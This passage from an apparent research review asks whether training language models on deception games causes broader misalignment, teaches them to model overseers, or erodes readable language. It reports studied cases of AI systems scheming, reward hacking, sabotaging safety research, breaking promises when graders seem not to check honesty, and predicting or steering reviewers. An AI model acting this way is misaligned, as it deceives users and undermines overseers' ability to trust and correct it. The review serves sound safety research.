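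Even among games, training improved results in only some types. In a tournament of 17 competitive games, the improvement came from hidden-role games and, for two of the three model sizes, from bargaining. Ratings in bluffing and social-strategy games did not change significantly.

### How a narrow lesson can change a model's character

A result from programming gives researchers a specific reason to worry that habits learned in games could spread beyond them. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to programming, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no harmful answers to these questions.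 With GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50 per cent. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

The control experiments suggest why this happens. Models did not change in this way when they were trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching. In the teaching examples the assistant was doing what the user asked, whereas in the original training data it was quietly harming them. Betley and colleagues therefore propose that the apparent intent behind a model's answers matters more than their content. On this account, the model learns from training what sort of agent it is and then behaves like that agent elsewhere. They cite research that found that training on insecure code strengthens a "toxic persona" feature inside such models, which then becomes active in unrelated conversations.

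In 2025, Anthropic reported a similar spread from RL. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also sabotaged safety research, and half of its answers to simple questions such as "What are your goals?" contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned. Adding a line to the training prompt that gave permission to cheat, a technique called inoculation prompting, removed the wider misbehaviour, although the model cheated just as often. Anthropic compared this to the party game Mafia, in which we don't consider a friend unethical for lying.

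Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that the model could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat without permission became broadly misaligned, while those trained with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. But they also mention another replication, on different models, that found no measurable benefit from permission.

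A small calculation shows what this mechanism would predict for games. Suppose training treats each rewarded statement as evidence about the speaker, and begins with a 1 per cent chance that the speaker is deceitful. Deceitful people lie to a customer 90 per cent of the time when it pays, and honest people do so 1 per cent of the time. After one rewarded lie to a customer, the chance that the speaker is deceitful becomes

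0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.48

In Werewolf, an honest person who draws the wolf card lies about as often as anyone else, say 90 per cent of the time. The same calculation then gives

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.9) = 0.01

A lie told in an openly declared game carries no information about character, so the estimate of character does not change. Real training does not calculate probabilities like this, but such lies should still spread less to other situations than unexplained lies.

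The protection would cover only behaviour the game allows. Honest people bluff at poker but don't mark the cards, so a model rewarded for tampering with the score would learn that it is a cheat. By the same reasoning, El and Zou's sales training is more worrying than Werewolf, because the model was told to stay truthful but rewarded for whatever pleased the audience.

Another explanation leads to the same prediction without referring to character. Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that a prompt asking for a trait narrows the gap between what the model already does and what training demands, leaving less to learn. In GRPO, if all eight attempts at a deal contain a lie, the winners and losers have all lied, so the update does not favour lying. If only one attempt contains a lie and it is the only one to win, it scores 1.75 above the group's average of −0.75. Dividing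 by the standard deviation of about 0.66 gives an advantage of about 2.6, and lying becomes more likely. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a companion paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found support for this idea, since prompts that drew out the unwanted behaviour more strongly gave better protection.

If that is right, the models most at risk from a game of deception are those that begin by playing it honestly, because they have the most to learn from being rewarded for lying. Such models are not typical. In *Four Bridges*, models with no special training on the game deceived at an average rate of 73 per cent, though individual models ranged from 6 to 100 per cent.

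### Confined or merely hidden

Training prompts that permit a bad behaviour can also hide the habit without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) re-examined models that had seemed harmless after training on insecure code written for teaching. GPT-4.1 trained this way was significantly misaligned when the test questions included cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was educational. Inoculation prompting had the same weakness. Harmless prompts similar in form to the training prompt could trigger bad behaviour, as could prompts with the opposite meaning.

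They also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish and contained something poisonous. When asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, the model never gave a misaligned answer, so it would have passed ordinary safety tests. But when the question was about a fishing trip instead, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

For a model trained on games, the cues might be hidden information, named rivals, a vote, or a side that has to win. Much ordinary work has some of these, such as negotiating with a supplier, where an assistant has private information and a rival. The AI-LieDar conversations give the assistant a motive to deceive but are not much like a game of Werewolf, so they may miss habits that would return in a more similar setting. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts brought back more of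 the suppressed behaviour when the model's internal activity was closer to its activity under the training prompt. Researchers could use the same measure to find the office tasks where the model's internal activity is closest to its activity during Werewolf, and test those first.

Later training may not solve the problem either. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The models then did well on the standard questions but could still give misaligned answers when asked to format their replies as code. This resembles Ngo's worry about a CEO whose early lessons survive beneath good behaviour, but the model need not be pretending, because it has learned to behave differently when writing code.

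Two findings make training on games look safer. First, models showed less conditional misalignment, though still some, when they trained on text they had produced themselves, as they do in RL on games. Second, *Countdown-Code* (2026) used RL to teach two Qwen models to exploit a loophole under a prompt that suggested it. The models exploited the loophole almost every time during training, but almost never once the prompt was removed. However, the test did not include prompts that resembled the original.

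The rules of a game are also written in plain language, so a user could bring back the deceptive behaviour by typing them in. This weakness matters in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, studied the problem in models trained to give reckless advice. On the tasks where the comparison was informative, typing the original label brought back misaligned answers at rates of 12 to 32 per cent. When the researchers replaced the label with a new token that users cannot type, the rate was at most 8 per cent.

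A developer could mark every training game with such a token and remove the token before release. But the method did not work for sycophancy, which resembles the social deception in these games more than reckless sports advice does. Africa and Holmes also conclude that the method prevents users from eliciting the behaviour but does not remove it from the model.

Models might not need to be told that they are playing a game, since human writing already treats bluffing in games as fair play. In their main experiment, Jose and Stastny trained Llama before RL on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating on tests as a helpful way to find faults. The model came to endorse this view, even when challenged, yet after learning to cheat it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. The researchers think the documents failed because they had to overturn an existing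 association between cheating and bad character. Documents that created a new association did change how later training generalized. Bluffing in Werewolf isn't already associated with bad character, so learning it may be less likely to cause misalignment outside the game than learning to cheat was. Nobody has tested this, so developers would still be wise to state in every prompt that the model is playing a game.

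### When cheating does not change a model's character

There is also evidence against the theory that habits spread through character. In 2026, researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B by RL on programming tasks with many loopholes. Both models learned to cheat, and they also cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. But scores stayed close to zero on Anthropic's tests for sabotage, pretended alignment and similar behaviour, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed before training.

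The researchers then tried to make broader misalignment more likely by telling the model, partway through training, that cheating was unsafe and unacceptable while continuing to reward it. If training teaches a model what sort of agent it is, cheating despite this warning should teach it that it is a badly behaved one. Cheating dropped for a while and then returned, and results on the tests for broader misalignment hardly changed.

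The models themselves are probably not the explanation, since both became broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on examples of bad behaviour instead. One difference is that nobody had described the loopholes to these models, whereas Anthropic had trained its model on documents about them and Jose and Stastny gave hints in the prompt. Naming the behaviour may help a model connect it to a type of character. Another difference is the variety of loopholes, which may have taught the models a set of tricks to try rather than an identity as a cheat. Nobody has cleanly tested either explanation, and the training may have been too weak.

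The results of He and colleagues fit quite well with the idea that a model learns a set of tricks from games. Their model carried a tactic from one setting to another and showed no sign of having become broadly malicious, though they did not test for this outside the games. If RL on games usually works this way, developers should look less for models that praise dictators and more for specific behaviors, such as answering evasively or blaming someone who can't disprove the accusation.

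Power-seeking might spread separately from malice. In a small experiment, a researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 6,000 examples of a Machiavellian persona manoeuvring for influence at work, after filtering out those that suggested open malice. The model then sought influence in other settings, including a gaming guild and scenarios about its own oversight. A language model scored the replies from 1 to 100, with averages of 54 for covert power-seeking and 46 for open misalignment.

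The researcher concluded that the two traits are distinct and need separate tests. But the 8-point gap is modest and the original model scored low on both, so the result looks more like two traits that rose together by different amounts. The model also learned by imitating examples of power-seeking. In a competitive game, it would have to discover for itself that gathering influence is rewarded, and it might learn only that this is true in that game. The experiment still gives a good reason not to rely on tests for open malice, since a model that tries to make itself indispensable can sound polite.

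### Training without a rival is not a clean baseline

Comparing training in games with solitary training needs care, because RL without an opponent can also teach deceit if the judge is flawed. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models to please simulated users, with no opponent. Half the users wanted sound advice and the other half wanted approval, even for something harmful. When a user who hoped to become a fashion model was considering taking up smoking, one trained model said they would be "a fool not to try". The same model gave a cautious new parent sensible suggestions about stress.

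Larger models exploited vulnerable users less when acting as a life coach (a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more when acting as a general chatbot (+0.81). Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to features such as the role in the prompt and how openly the prompt revealed the user's weakness. Changes in these features could easily outweigh the effect of adding a rival, so a fair test of that effect has to keep the role and the cues the same.

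Long RL can also make honesty depend on what the model thinks its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares an early and a late RL checkpoint after giving each one different beliefs about its grader. The late checkpoint broke explicit promises 9 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far more often when it believed only finishing the task counted. The early checkpoint's behaviour differed only slightly between the two beliefs. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model could falsify a log. A model might therefore look honest in a test that is obviously about honesty, whether it was trained in games or alone.

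There is some evidence that deception in games and dishonesty elsewhere have a common source. In *Four Bridges*, researchers reduced Qwen3.6-27B's deception in a game by adjusting the model's internal activity, and stronger adjustments worked better. Other researchers had developed this method on cases where models report on themselves. Since its effect carried over from self-reports to a game, bad habits learned in games may also carry over to other settings. But *Lies We Can See* (2026) tested 12 models and found no reliable link between their scores on an honesty test and how often they won as the impostor in a game based on Among Us. GPT-5 scored high for honesty and won about as often as the average model. Twelve models are too few to rule out a link, and winning as an impostor measures a model's ability more than its tendency to deceive.

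### An experiment that would settle the matter

The Trust-and-Split comparison described earlier would show whether rivalry teaches lying inside a task. To find out whether the habit spreads, researchers need to vary two things separately: whether the model has a rival, and whether its deceit has an innocent explanation. They could train copies of the same model in six ways:

| Training | What the prompt describes | What earns reward |
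|---|---|---|
| Declared game | A game in which hidden players may lie | Escaping detection |
| Undeclared contest | A staff meeting to find out who leaked a file, with a request to be truthful | Escaping detection |
| Finders only | The same declared game | Finding the hidden players |
| Shared score | A game with the same roles and no opposing team | The whole group's result |
| Solitary puzzle | A transcript of a finished game | Naming the hidden players correctly |
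| Solitary deceit | The same leak, with a fixed program asking the questions | An answer that clears the model, true or not |

Comparing the declared game with the undeclared contest would test whether permission to deceive stops the habit from spreading outside the game. Comparing the undeclared contest with solitary deceit would show whether an adapting rival has any effect beyond that of rewarding lies. The copies trained only as finders would show what a model learns from a contest when it has no reason to deceive. The shared score and the solitary puzzle would provide the honest baselines that He and colleagues lacked. Every copy would need the same number of updates and about the same amount of text, with no imitation stage, and each kind of training would need at least five runs.

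Tests should cover specific habits as well as general malice. Researchers could use AI-LieDar to measure concealment with and without a motive to deceive. In the original experiments, removing the motive raised the rate of truthful answers by about 40 per cent. If a trained model stayed evasive without a motive, it would probably have learned a vague style of speech rather than a strategy.

Jose and Stastny used a test that would suit a model that has learned to accuse innocent villagers in Werewolf. In it, an AI trading assistant learns that its firm will expand its role if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it could invent the offence. The file-sorting task described earlier would measure whether the model takes more access than it needs. Each test should come in several versions, ranging from ordinary office work to something close to Werewolf, and some versions should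 give the model reason to think that nobody is grading its honesty.

If the copies trained on the declared game behave like those trained on the puzzle, even in the versions closest to Werewolf, the case against competition becomes much weaker for games of that kind. If lying spreads only from the undeclared contest and solitary deceit, the main problem is that the lying was unexplained, and developers can deal with much of that through prompts and rewards. The case against competition would be strengthened most if lying spread clearly more from the undeclared contest than from solitary deceit, or if it spread from the declared game despite the game's rules. The researchers would also have to repeat the tests after ordinary safety training, to see whether the training removed the habit or only narrowed the conditions in which it appears.

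An experiment needs about 1,250 conversations per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change from 25 to 30 per cent. That is more than four times as many as He and colleagues used, and more are needed if results differ much between runs. The model also has to be large enough. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment nearly absent in weaker models and most common in GPT-4.1, the strongest they tested. If habits from games spread in the same way, finding no such effect in a model the size of Qwen3-4B would be weak evidence about the systems that companies release.

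## Whether modelling opponents becomes modelling overseers

Opponent modelling is an ability, so it could spread from games to dealings with overseers even if a habit of lying did not. Game training would weaken oversight in this way only if four things all happened:

1. The model learns to represent what an opponent knows or will do, and not just which moves tend to win.
2. What it learns works on opponents it has never met.
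3. It applies the skill to a person or program that checks its work.
4. It has a motive to use the skill against that overseer, and not, for example, to explain its work more clearly.

There is some evidence on the first two steps from models trained on games and negotiation, but almost none on the last two.

### What another player knows

Psychologists test this ability with a story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Sally still thinks the marble is in the basket, which is a false first-order belief, or belief about the world. Now suppose Sally saw the move through a window. She knows where the marble is, but Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is in the basket. Anne has a second-order belief, or belief about a belief, and any trick she plans depends on that belief being right. If Sally is a code reviewer and the marble is a test that has started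 to fail, a model can use the same reasoning to work out whether the reviewer knows about the failure.

Language models can solve the basic version without game training. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct does this by examining its attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. They copied one head's output from a story in which a character doesn't see the move into a matching story in which she does, and measured how far the model's answer shifted. One group of heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48, detected that the character's belief no longer matched the world. A later group retrieved the answer.

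Mostly the same heads did this when the story was about an out-of-date photograph, or when a Python program kept a copy of a list that had since changed. The pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.90 with the pattern for code and at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs. The model seems to have a general way of noticing that a record is out of date. A reviewer's knowledge is also a record that can go out of date, which makes the third step more plausible. But the ability is brittle. Sahin and colleagues cite a test using stories designed to be difficult, on which GPT-4o, an older model, was right only 9 per cent of the time.

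Knowing what people want or believe is different from knowing what they will do. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, measured both abilities in a negotiation model with 4 billion parameters. Before training, it identified the other side's private preferences 62 per cent of the time and predicted its next action about 54 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained the model, without having it compete against anyone, to imitate written negotiations by GPT-5.2 that included explicit guesses about the other side. Its accuracy in predicting the next action rose by about 30 percentage points, while its accuracy on preferences ended between 63 and 71 per cent. Across the trained models, only next-action prediction was associated with better deals.

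Win rates do not measure either skill. He and colleagues did label speeches in which a player reasoned about what another player knew, and they also labelled speeches that cited evidence. About a quarter of the labels they checked across these two categories were wrong, so they rely on these labels only for large differences.

### One opponent's habits

The clearest evidence on the second step is the finding, mentioned in the first section, that RL made He and colleagues' model better at hiding only against the opponent it had trained with. These are the full win rates, in per cent, over 360 games each:

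| Side | Opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 RL updates | After 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the hidden players | Gemma-3-27B (training opponent) | 26.1 | 44.4 | 61.1 | 66.4 |
| Finding the hidden players | Qwen3.8-27B (new) | 30.8 | 40.8 | 57.2 | 54.2 |
| Hiding | Gemma-3-27B (training opponent) | 45.8 | 51.9 | 74.4 | 63.9 |
| Hiding | Qwen3.8-27B (new) | 26.7 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 35.6 |

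Over the first 180 updates, the model improved by about 16 points at finding hidden players against either opponent. It also improved by 22.5 points at hiding from Gemma. There were too few games to rule out a gain of about 7 points in hiding from Qwen, but enough to rule out one as large as 22.5, so the model seems to have learned what works against Gemma in particular.

The skill that carried over may have been coordination rather than opponent modelling. After RL, the villagers in Werewolf voted unanimously in 64 per cent of rounds, up from 35, and the Seer shared its findings more often. Sharing information and voting together works against any wolf, regardless of what it is thinking.

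The model's failure at hiding is only weakly reassuring, because RL trained it against a single frozen opponent. The imitation stage, which used games against nine different models, raised the hiding players' win rate against Qwen by 10.8 points. Some of that gain probably came from making fewer incoherent statements, but He and colleagues also suggest that a model may need a varied pool of opponents to learn deception that transfers. Developers who train against such a pool, as OpenAI did with its attacker, would remove the limitation that may have kept this model's skill narrow.

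### Puzzles with shortcuts

Models can also learn narrow tricks from puzzles about beliefs. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on every combination of three sets of such puzzles. Accuracy on one set rose from 27.0 to 91.5 per cent. On a fourth set, which none of the models had trained on, the trained models scored between 56.9 and 61.8 per cent, compared with 59.2 for the original model. Most of the benefit also disappeared when questions about the same kind of conversation asked for a list of people instead of a yes or no. On those questions, the best trained model scored 45.9 per cent and the original 43.0. *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (2026), a later version of the study, reports that improvements on unfamiliar puzzles came and went unpredictably during training.

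A model trained on first- to third-order beliefs scored 73 per cent on first-order questions but 94 per cent on fourth-order ones ("A believes that B believes that C believes that D thinks..."), which it had never practised. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found a likely explanation for this anomaly. In that question set, the answer to a hard question is almost always where the object was when the first person named in the question left the room. This rule correctly answers 99 per cent of the third- and fourth-order questions without any reasoning about beliefs.

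Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts in four of eight popular datasets, including all three that Sarangi and Salam used for training. On datasets without shortcuts, RL with written reasoning did better than imitation (89 against 83 per cent on one set of stories) and generalised better to unfamiliar settings. So RL can teach more general reasoning about beliefs when there is no easier way to score. A frozen opponent with predictable weaknesses gives the model an easier way, much as a dataset with shortcuts does.

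Negotiation skill carried over mainly between tasks with similar structures. Hua and colleagues trained separate models on six tasks and tested each model on all six, scoring results from 0 to 1. Training on haggling over Craigslist items raised the score on Marketplace, another price-haggling task, from 0.17 to 0.49. Training on scheduling meetings lowered the Craigslist score from 0.32 to 0.17. A model that had only imitated example Craigslist negotiations already scored 0.44 on Marketplace, so RL added little to the gain in haggling.

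If the same pattern holds for oversight, the games that matter most are those that resemble it. In oversight, a reviewer reads a report, checks some of its claims and approves or rejects it. Arguing before a judge is much closer to this than haggling over a price.

### Steering an opponent that learns

Overseers change too, because developers retrain monitors and rewrite tests after seeing what a model does. A model might therefore gain by influencing what its overseer learns. This would be a case of opponent shaping, which means choosing actions for their effect on what another learning agent comes to do. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, showed that language models can do this to each other in simple games. Their method, ShapeLLM, trains one model as a shaper against an ordinary learner:

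1. The two play 20 rounds, after which the ordinary learner updates its weights to raise its own score.
2. They repeat this until they have played five such episodes. The shaper's weights stay fixed, but it sees the last move and a running count of past outcomes.
3. The shaper then updates its weights using its total score from all five episodes.

The total includes rounds played after the opponent has learned, so the shaper can gain from a move that loses points now but makes the opponent easier to exploit later. In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up always defecting and earned 1 point each per round. A shaper earned 3.96 and its opponent 0.10, which means the opponent kept cooperating while the shaper almost always defected. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it again. Giving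 an ordinary learner a summary of past moves did not produce this result.

Shaping can also help the other player, and so can inferring a partner's intentions. In the stag hunt, where two players do best by hunting large prey together, a shaper raised both players' average payoff from 1.30 to 3.96.

These players were copies of a very small model, Gemma-2-2b-it, that chose between two letters and exchanged no messages. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a new shaper for each opponent, so they did not test whether a shaper can steer an opponent it was not trained against. A shaper also does not need to represent its opponent's beliefs, since it may learn only which moves lead to which outcomes. To learn to steer an overseer in the same way, a model would need a reward that spans several revisions of its grader, which RL against a fixed grader does not provide.

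### Learning about graders without a rival

A model can learn about its overseers without training against an opponent. When people grade its answers, it gets the most reward for answers they judge to be good, so predicting their judgments is directly useful. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback made a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right, but no better at the tasks.

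The promise-breaking experiment in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* shows how strongly a model's beliefs about its grader can affect its behaviour. The researchers trained copies of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs about their grader. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and not honesty, raised the rate of broken promises by 16 percentage points at an early checkpoint and by 78 at a late one. The average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 33 points for the original GPT-OSS-120B and 86 for a copy trained to cheat on tests.

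OpenAI reports in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that its models reasoned more about grading and oversight as RL went on. Frontier models now show signs of recognising evaluations.

Researchers disagree about how flexible this behaviour is. The LessWrong post *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* accepts that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, but argues that many of their bad habits in ordinary use are reflexes that earned reward in training and persist where they no longer help. For example, Claude Opus may keep making its work look more successful than it is even after acknowledging that the user dislikes this. The hiding players that could beat Gemma but not Qwen may have learned similar reflexes. Reflexes are easier to deal with than a general model of the overseer, because changing the check can make them ineffective.

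### What competition would add

Ordinary grading already teaches models about their graders, so the case against competition depends on what competition adds. It could add practice against opponents that, unlike a fixed grader, look for new ways to catch the model. A model that has to beat many such opponents may learn a general skill of finding weaknesses. Hidden-role games also give practice with second-order beliefs, because a hidden player has to judge what the others think it knows.

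Competition does less to give a model a motive for deceiving its overseers than to teach it the skill. In Werewolf, a program decides who won, so the model gains by fooling villagers, not by fooling its grader. That reward gives it no reason to treat a code reviewer as an opponent. A fallible grader does supply a motive, because misleading it raises the score. The greatest risk may therefore come from combining the two, so that a model learns the skill from games and gets the motive from graded work. Debate combines them in a single task, because the judge that a debater tries to persuade also determines its reward.

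A skill that is welcome in one job can be harmful in another. Hua and colleagues trained a model to act as the buyer in Craigslist negotiations. Before training, it revealed its target price in 53 per cent of its messages, and after imitation training it did so in 1 per cent. Users would want a negotiator to keep its target price secret, but they would not want the same model to keep quiet about faults in its own work. The trained buyer also cited market prices it had made up, which fewer users would want.

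### Testing predictions about overseers

Researchers could measure the skill directly by asking a model, before and after game training, to predict reviewers' decisions. They would show two reviewers the same report on a program with a known fault, but show only one of them the log that reveals the fault. The model would predict what each reviewer knows and whether each will approve the program, and researchers would check its predictions against the reviewers' actual answers. Hua and colleagues measured the same two skills in negotiators, but this test would apply them to overseers. Researchers could make the test harder by asking the model whether a reviewer will think that the program's author knew about the fault.

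The model should get credit only if it is right about both reviewers. When one approves and the other rejects, a model that ignores what each has seen will give the same answer for both and score zero. Random guessing will succeed one time in four. Similar questions about out-of-date photographs would show whether the model had improved specifically at predicting overseers or at tracking any kind of record.

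Five copies of one model could take this test before and after equal amounts of RL:

| Training | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Hidden-role games against one frozen opponent | Whether narrow practice is enough |
| The same games against a varied pool | Whether variety makes the skill general |
| Problems with exact answers, solved alone | How much any RL helps |
| Work done alone for a fallible grader | How much ordinary grading teaches |
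| Half varied games, then half graded work | Whether the two add to each other |

If the copy trained for a fallible grader improved as much as the copies trained on games, competition would add little to the skill. If only training against the varied pool of opponents helped, the failure of He and colleagues' hiding players against Qwen would be better explained by their single training opponent than by a limit of games in general.

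To test the motive, researchers could use invented documents like those in the o3 experiment to give each trained copy opposite beliefs about what its reviewer rewards, then measure how much its honesty changes. A copy that predicts reviewers better but stays equally honest under both beliefs has gained the skill without a motive to misuse it. The most worrying result would be if the copy trained on both games and graded work predicted reviewers better than the copy trained only on graded work, and was at least as likely to give up honesty when it believed the reviewer rewarded something other than honesty.

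## Whether models trained on each other stay readable

Overseers can catch deception or collusion by reading what models write to each other, but only if the words still mean what they appear to mean. As training optimises models for a task, their messages can move away from ordinary human usage, which is called language drift. Small networks that learned together in the late 2010s drifted badly. Two recent experiments on larger models produced repetitive speech and some complete breakdowns, but no clear sign of a private code.

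### Why messages drift

Suppose one agent checks the shelves of a paint shop and another orders new stock, and both earn reward when the right paint arrives. The first agent's message affects the reward only through what the second agent orders. Both start with English because they learned it from human text. But if both keep learning, the second agent can learn to respond correctly to other messages, and the reward doesn't favour English over them.

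Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, separate three forms of drift, which they take from a paper by Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman published the same year. In the paint shop, they might look like this:

| Form of drift | Message | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Structural: grammar disappears | "red red red" | Three tins of red paint arrive |
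| Semantic: a word changes its meaning | "Please order three tins of blue paint." | Three tins of red paint arrive |
| Functional: a sentence changes its use | "Agreed, the order stays as it is." | The agent that agreed changes the order |

Anyone reading the messages would notice the missing grammar, but they would have to compare messages with deliveries to notice that "blue" means red. When an agent agrees and then changes the order, the words keep their dictionary meanings, but agreement no longer commits the agent to anything. Fluent text could also carry a meaning that only another trained model would detect.

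The review *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) points out that human speakers also adapt to shared conventions. Training games add to the pressure because agents need to communicate so little. Facebook's announcement of its negotiating bots gave the example of two agents dividing two books, one hat and three balls. The agents can divide these in only 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 ways, so five yes-or-no signals are enough to identify any division (2⁵ = 32), which is far less information than an English sentence contains.

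### The Facebook negotiators

That game comes from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), an experiment that Liao and colleagues later repeated with GPT-3.5. Lewis's group trained a small network on 5,808 negotiations between people, then used RL to improve its deals. When they updated both negotiators, the messages diverged from human language, so they froze one as an imitation of a person and updated only the other. After every four RL updates, they also trained that negotiator for a round on the human negotiations.

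Facebook's researchers adjusted the experiment because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, and the research continued (Kahn, 2026, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*). Their paper had described the remedy in June 2017, weeks before newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm. The press quoted samples of the drifted talk, including "balls have zero to me to me to me", and by the end of July the Telegraph had run the headline "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, complained that reporters had confused changing an experiment's parameters with shutting down an AI, according to Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017).

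It is less clear whether the bots had a working code. Kahn translates "i i can i i i everything else" as an offer to take three items and leave the rest. Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017) quotes a report in The Atlantic that such conversations sometimes still ended in a deal, but an occasional deal doesn't show that the bots understood each other. In the best-known sample, one bot sends almost the same line every time, whatever the other replies, so its messages can't have carried much information.

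Freezing one negotiator kept the sentences fluent but did not fully preserve how people use them. This change in use is functional drift, which a grammar check would miss. The strongest agent, which planned ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation, would sometimes begin with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a different offer, which real people found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned from the human data that few people keep bargaining after a message that starts this way.

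In 2026, agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, appeared to ask for private channels and a secret language. These requests aren't evidence of language drift. Kahn points out that the models were no longer in training, so they could not have learned a code from one another as Facebook's 2017 bots might have. They were probably imitating human writing, which includes science fiction and news reports about the Facebook bots. Some of the most widely shared posts were also linked to people marketing messaging apps.

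### Keeping English in place

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a game in which they could measure drift. One agent translates a French photo caption into English, and a second translates that English into German. Both agents had already learned to translate, but in the game the pair earns reward only for the German. The researchers had correct captions in all three languages, so they could score the English without rewarding it.

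They then tried adding two terms to the first agent's reward:

reward = log *p*(German | message) + β₁ log *p*(message) + β₂ log *p*(photo | message)

The first term is higher when the second agent finds the correct German more likely after reading the message. The second term is higher when an ordinary language model finds the message more likely as English. The third uses an image-matching program and is higher when the message makes it easier to pick out the right photo. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much the two additions count. The table gives the results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a correct one:

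| Training | English message | German result |
|---|---|---|
| None on the game | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second agent learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn, reward for German only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Fluency reward added | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Fluency and photo rewards added | 23.7 | 27.9 |

With a reward for German only, the German improved by 8 points while the English lost 15. One model began to write "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 test captions where "child" was correct, and the second agent still produced the German for "child". The fluency reward restored grammar but not always meaning, since a message can be good English and describe the wrong picture. In one example, the model trained with this reward wrote "a old man in a jacket", leaving out that the jacket was black. Adding the photo reward restored the colour.

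Forcing the agents' messages back towards English also improved the German translations. If the drifted messages had been an efficient code, the extra constraints should have made them worse. Much of the drift was therefore probably damage from noisy training, though some of it, like "punk", worked as a code.

Lu and colleagues used a similar translation game to test a remedy that needs no photos and no separate fluency score. They call it seeded iterated learning, and it repeats four steps:

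1. Copy the current pair of agents, the students, to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers on the task for a short time.
3. Have the teacher that writes English produce messages for many examples.
4. Train the student to imitate those messages for a limited number of steps, then let its partner adjust to it.

In a short period of imitation, the student picks up the teacher's regular patterns but not all its oddities. In most rounds, the student's English was more natural than its teacher's. Ordinary training raised the German score by 11.3 points but cut the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points without making the English worse. But when the researchers stopped the method partway through and returned to ordinary training, the English deteriorated sharply while the German kept improving. The reward keeps pushing the language to drift,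 so developers have to keep correcting it for as long as they train on that reward.

Supervised self-play, which trains on the task and on human examples weighted by α, is closer to what Facebook did. Lazaridou and colleagues also used it. When Lu and colleagues set α to 0.1, the agents did well at German but their English drifted. Setting α to 5 stopped the drift but left the German 3.6 points below the result from seeded iterated learning. A follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), reported that supervised self-play could collapse late in training, while seeded iterated learning moved further from human text. It combined the two methods to reduce both weaknesses.

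Researchers now usually train language models with a simpler safeguard, a penalty that grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy of the starting model. Piche and colleagues used such a penalty in their main experiments on language games, as did He and colleagues. The penalty discourages unusual wording, but it doesn't measure whether a speaker who says "I agree" then acts accordingly.

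### Copying and collapse in larger models

In the hidden-role games of He and colleagues, the model kept writing English but repeated other players more often. The researchers counted a speech as a near-copy if at least 60 per cent of all the different words in it and a recent speech from the same game appeared in both. Near-copies rose from 19 per cent of speeches before RL to 52 per cent after 120 updates, then fell to 24 per cent after 240.

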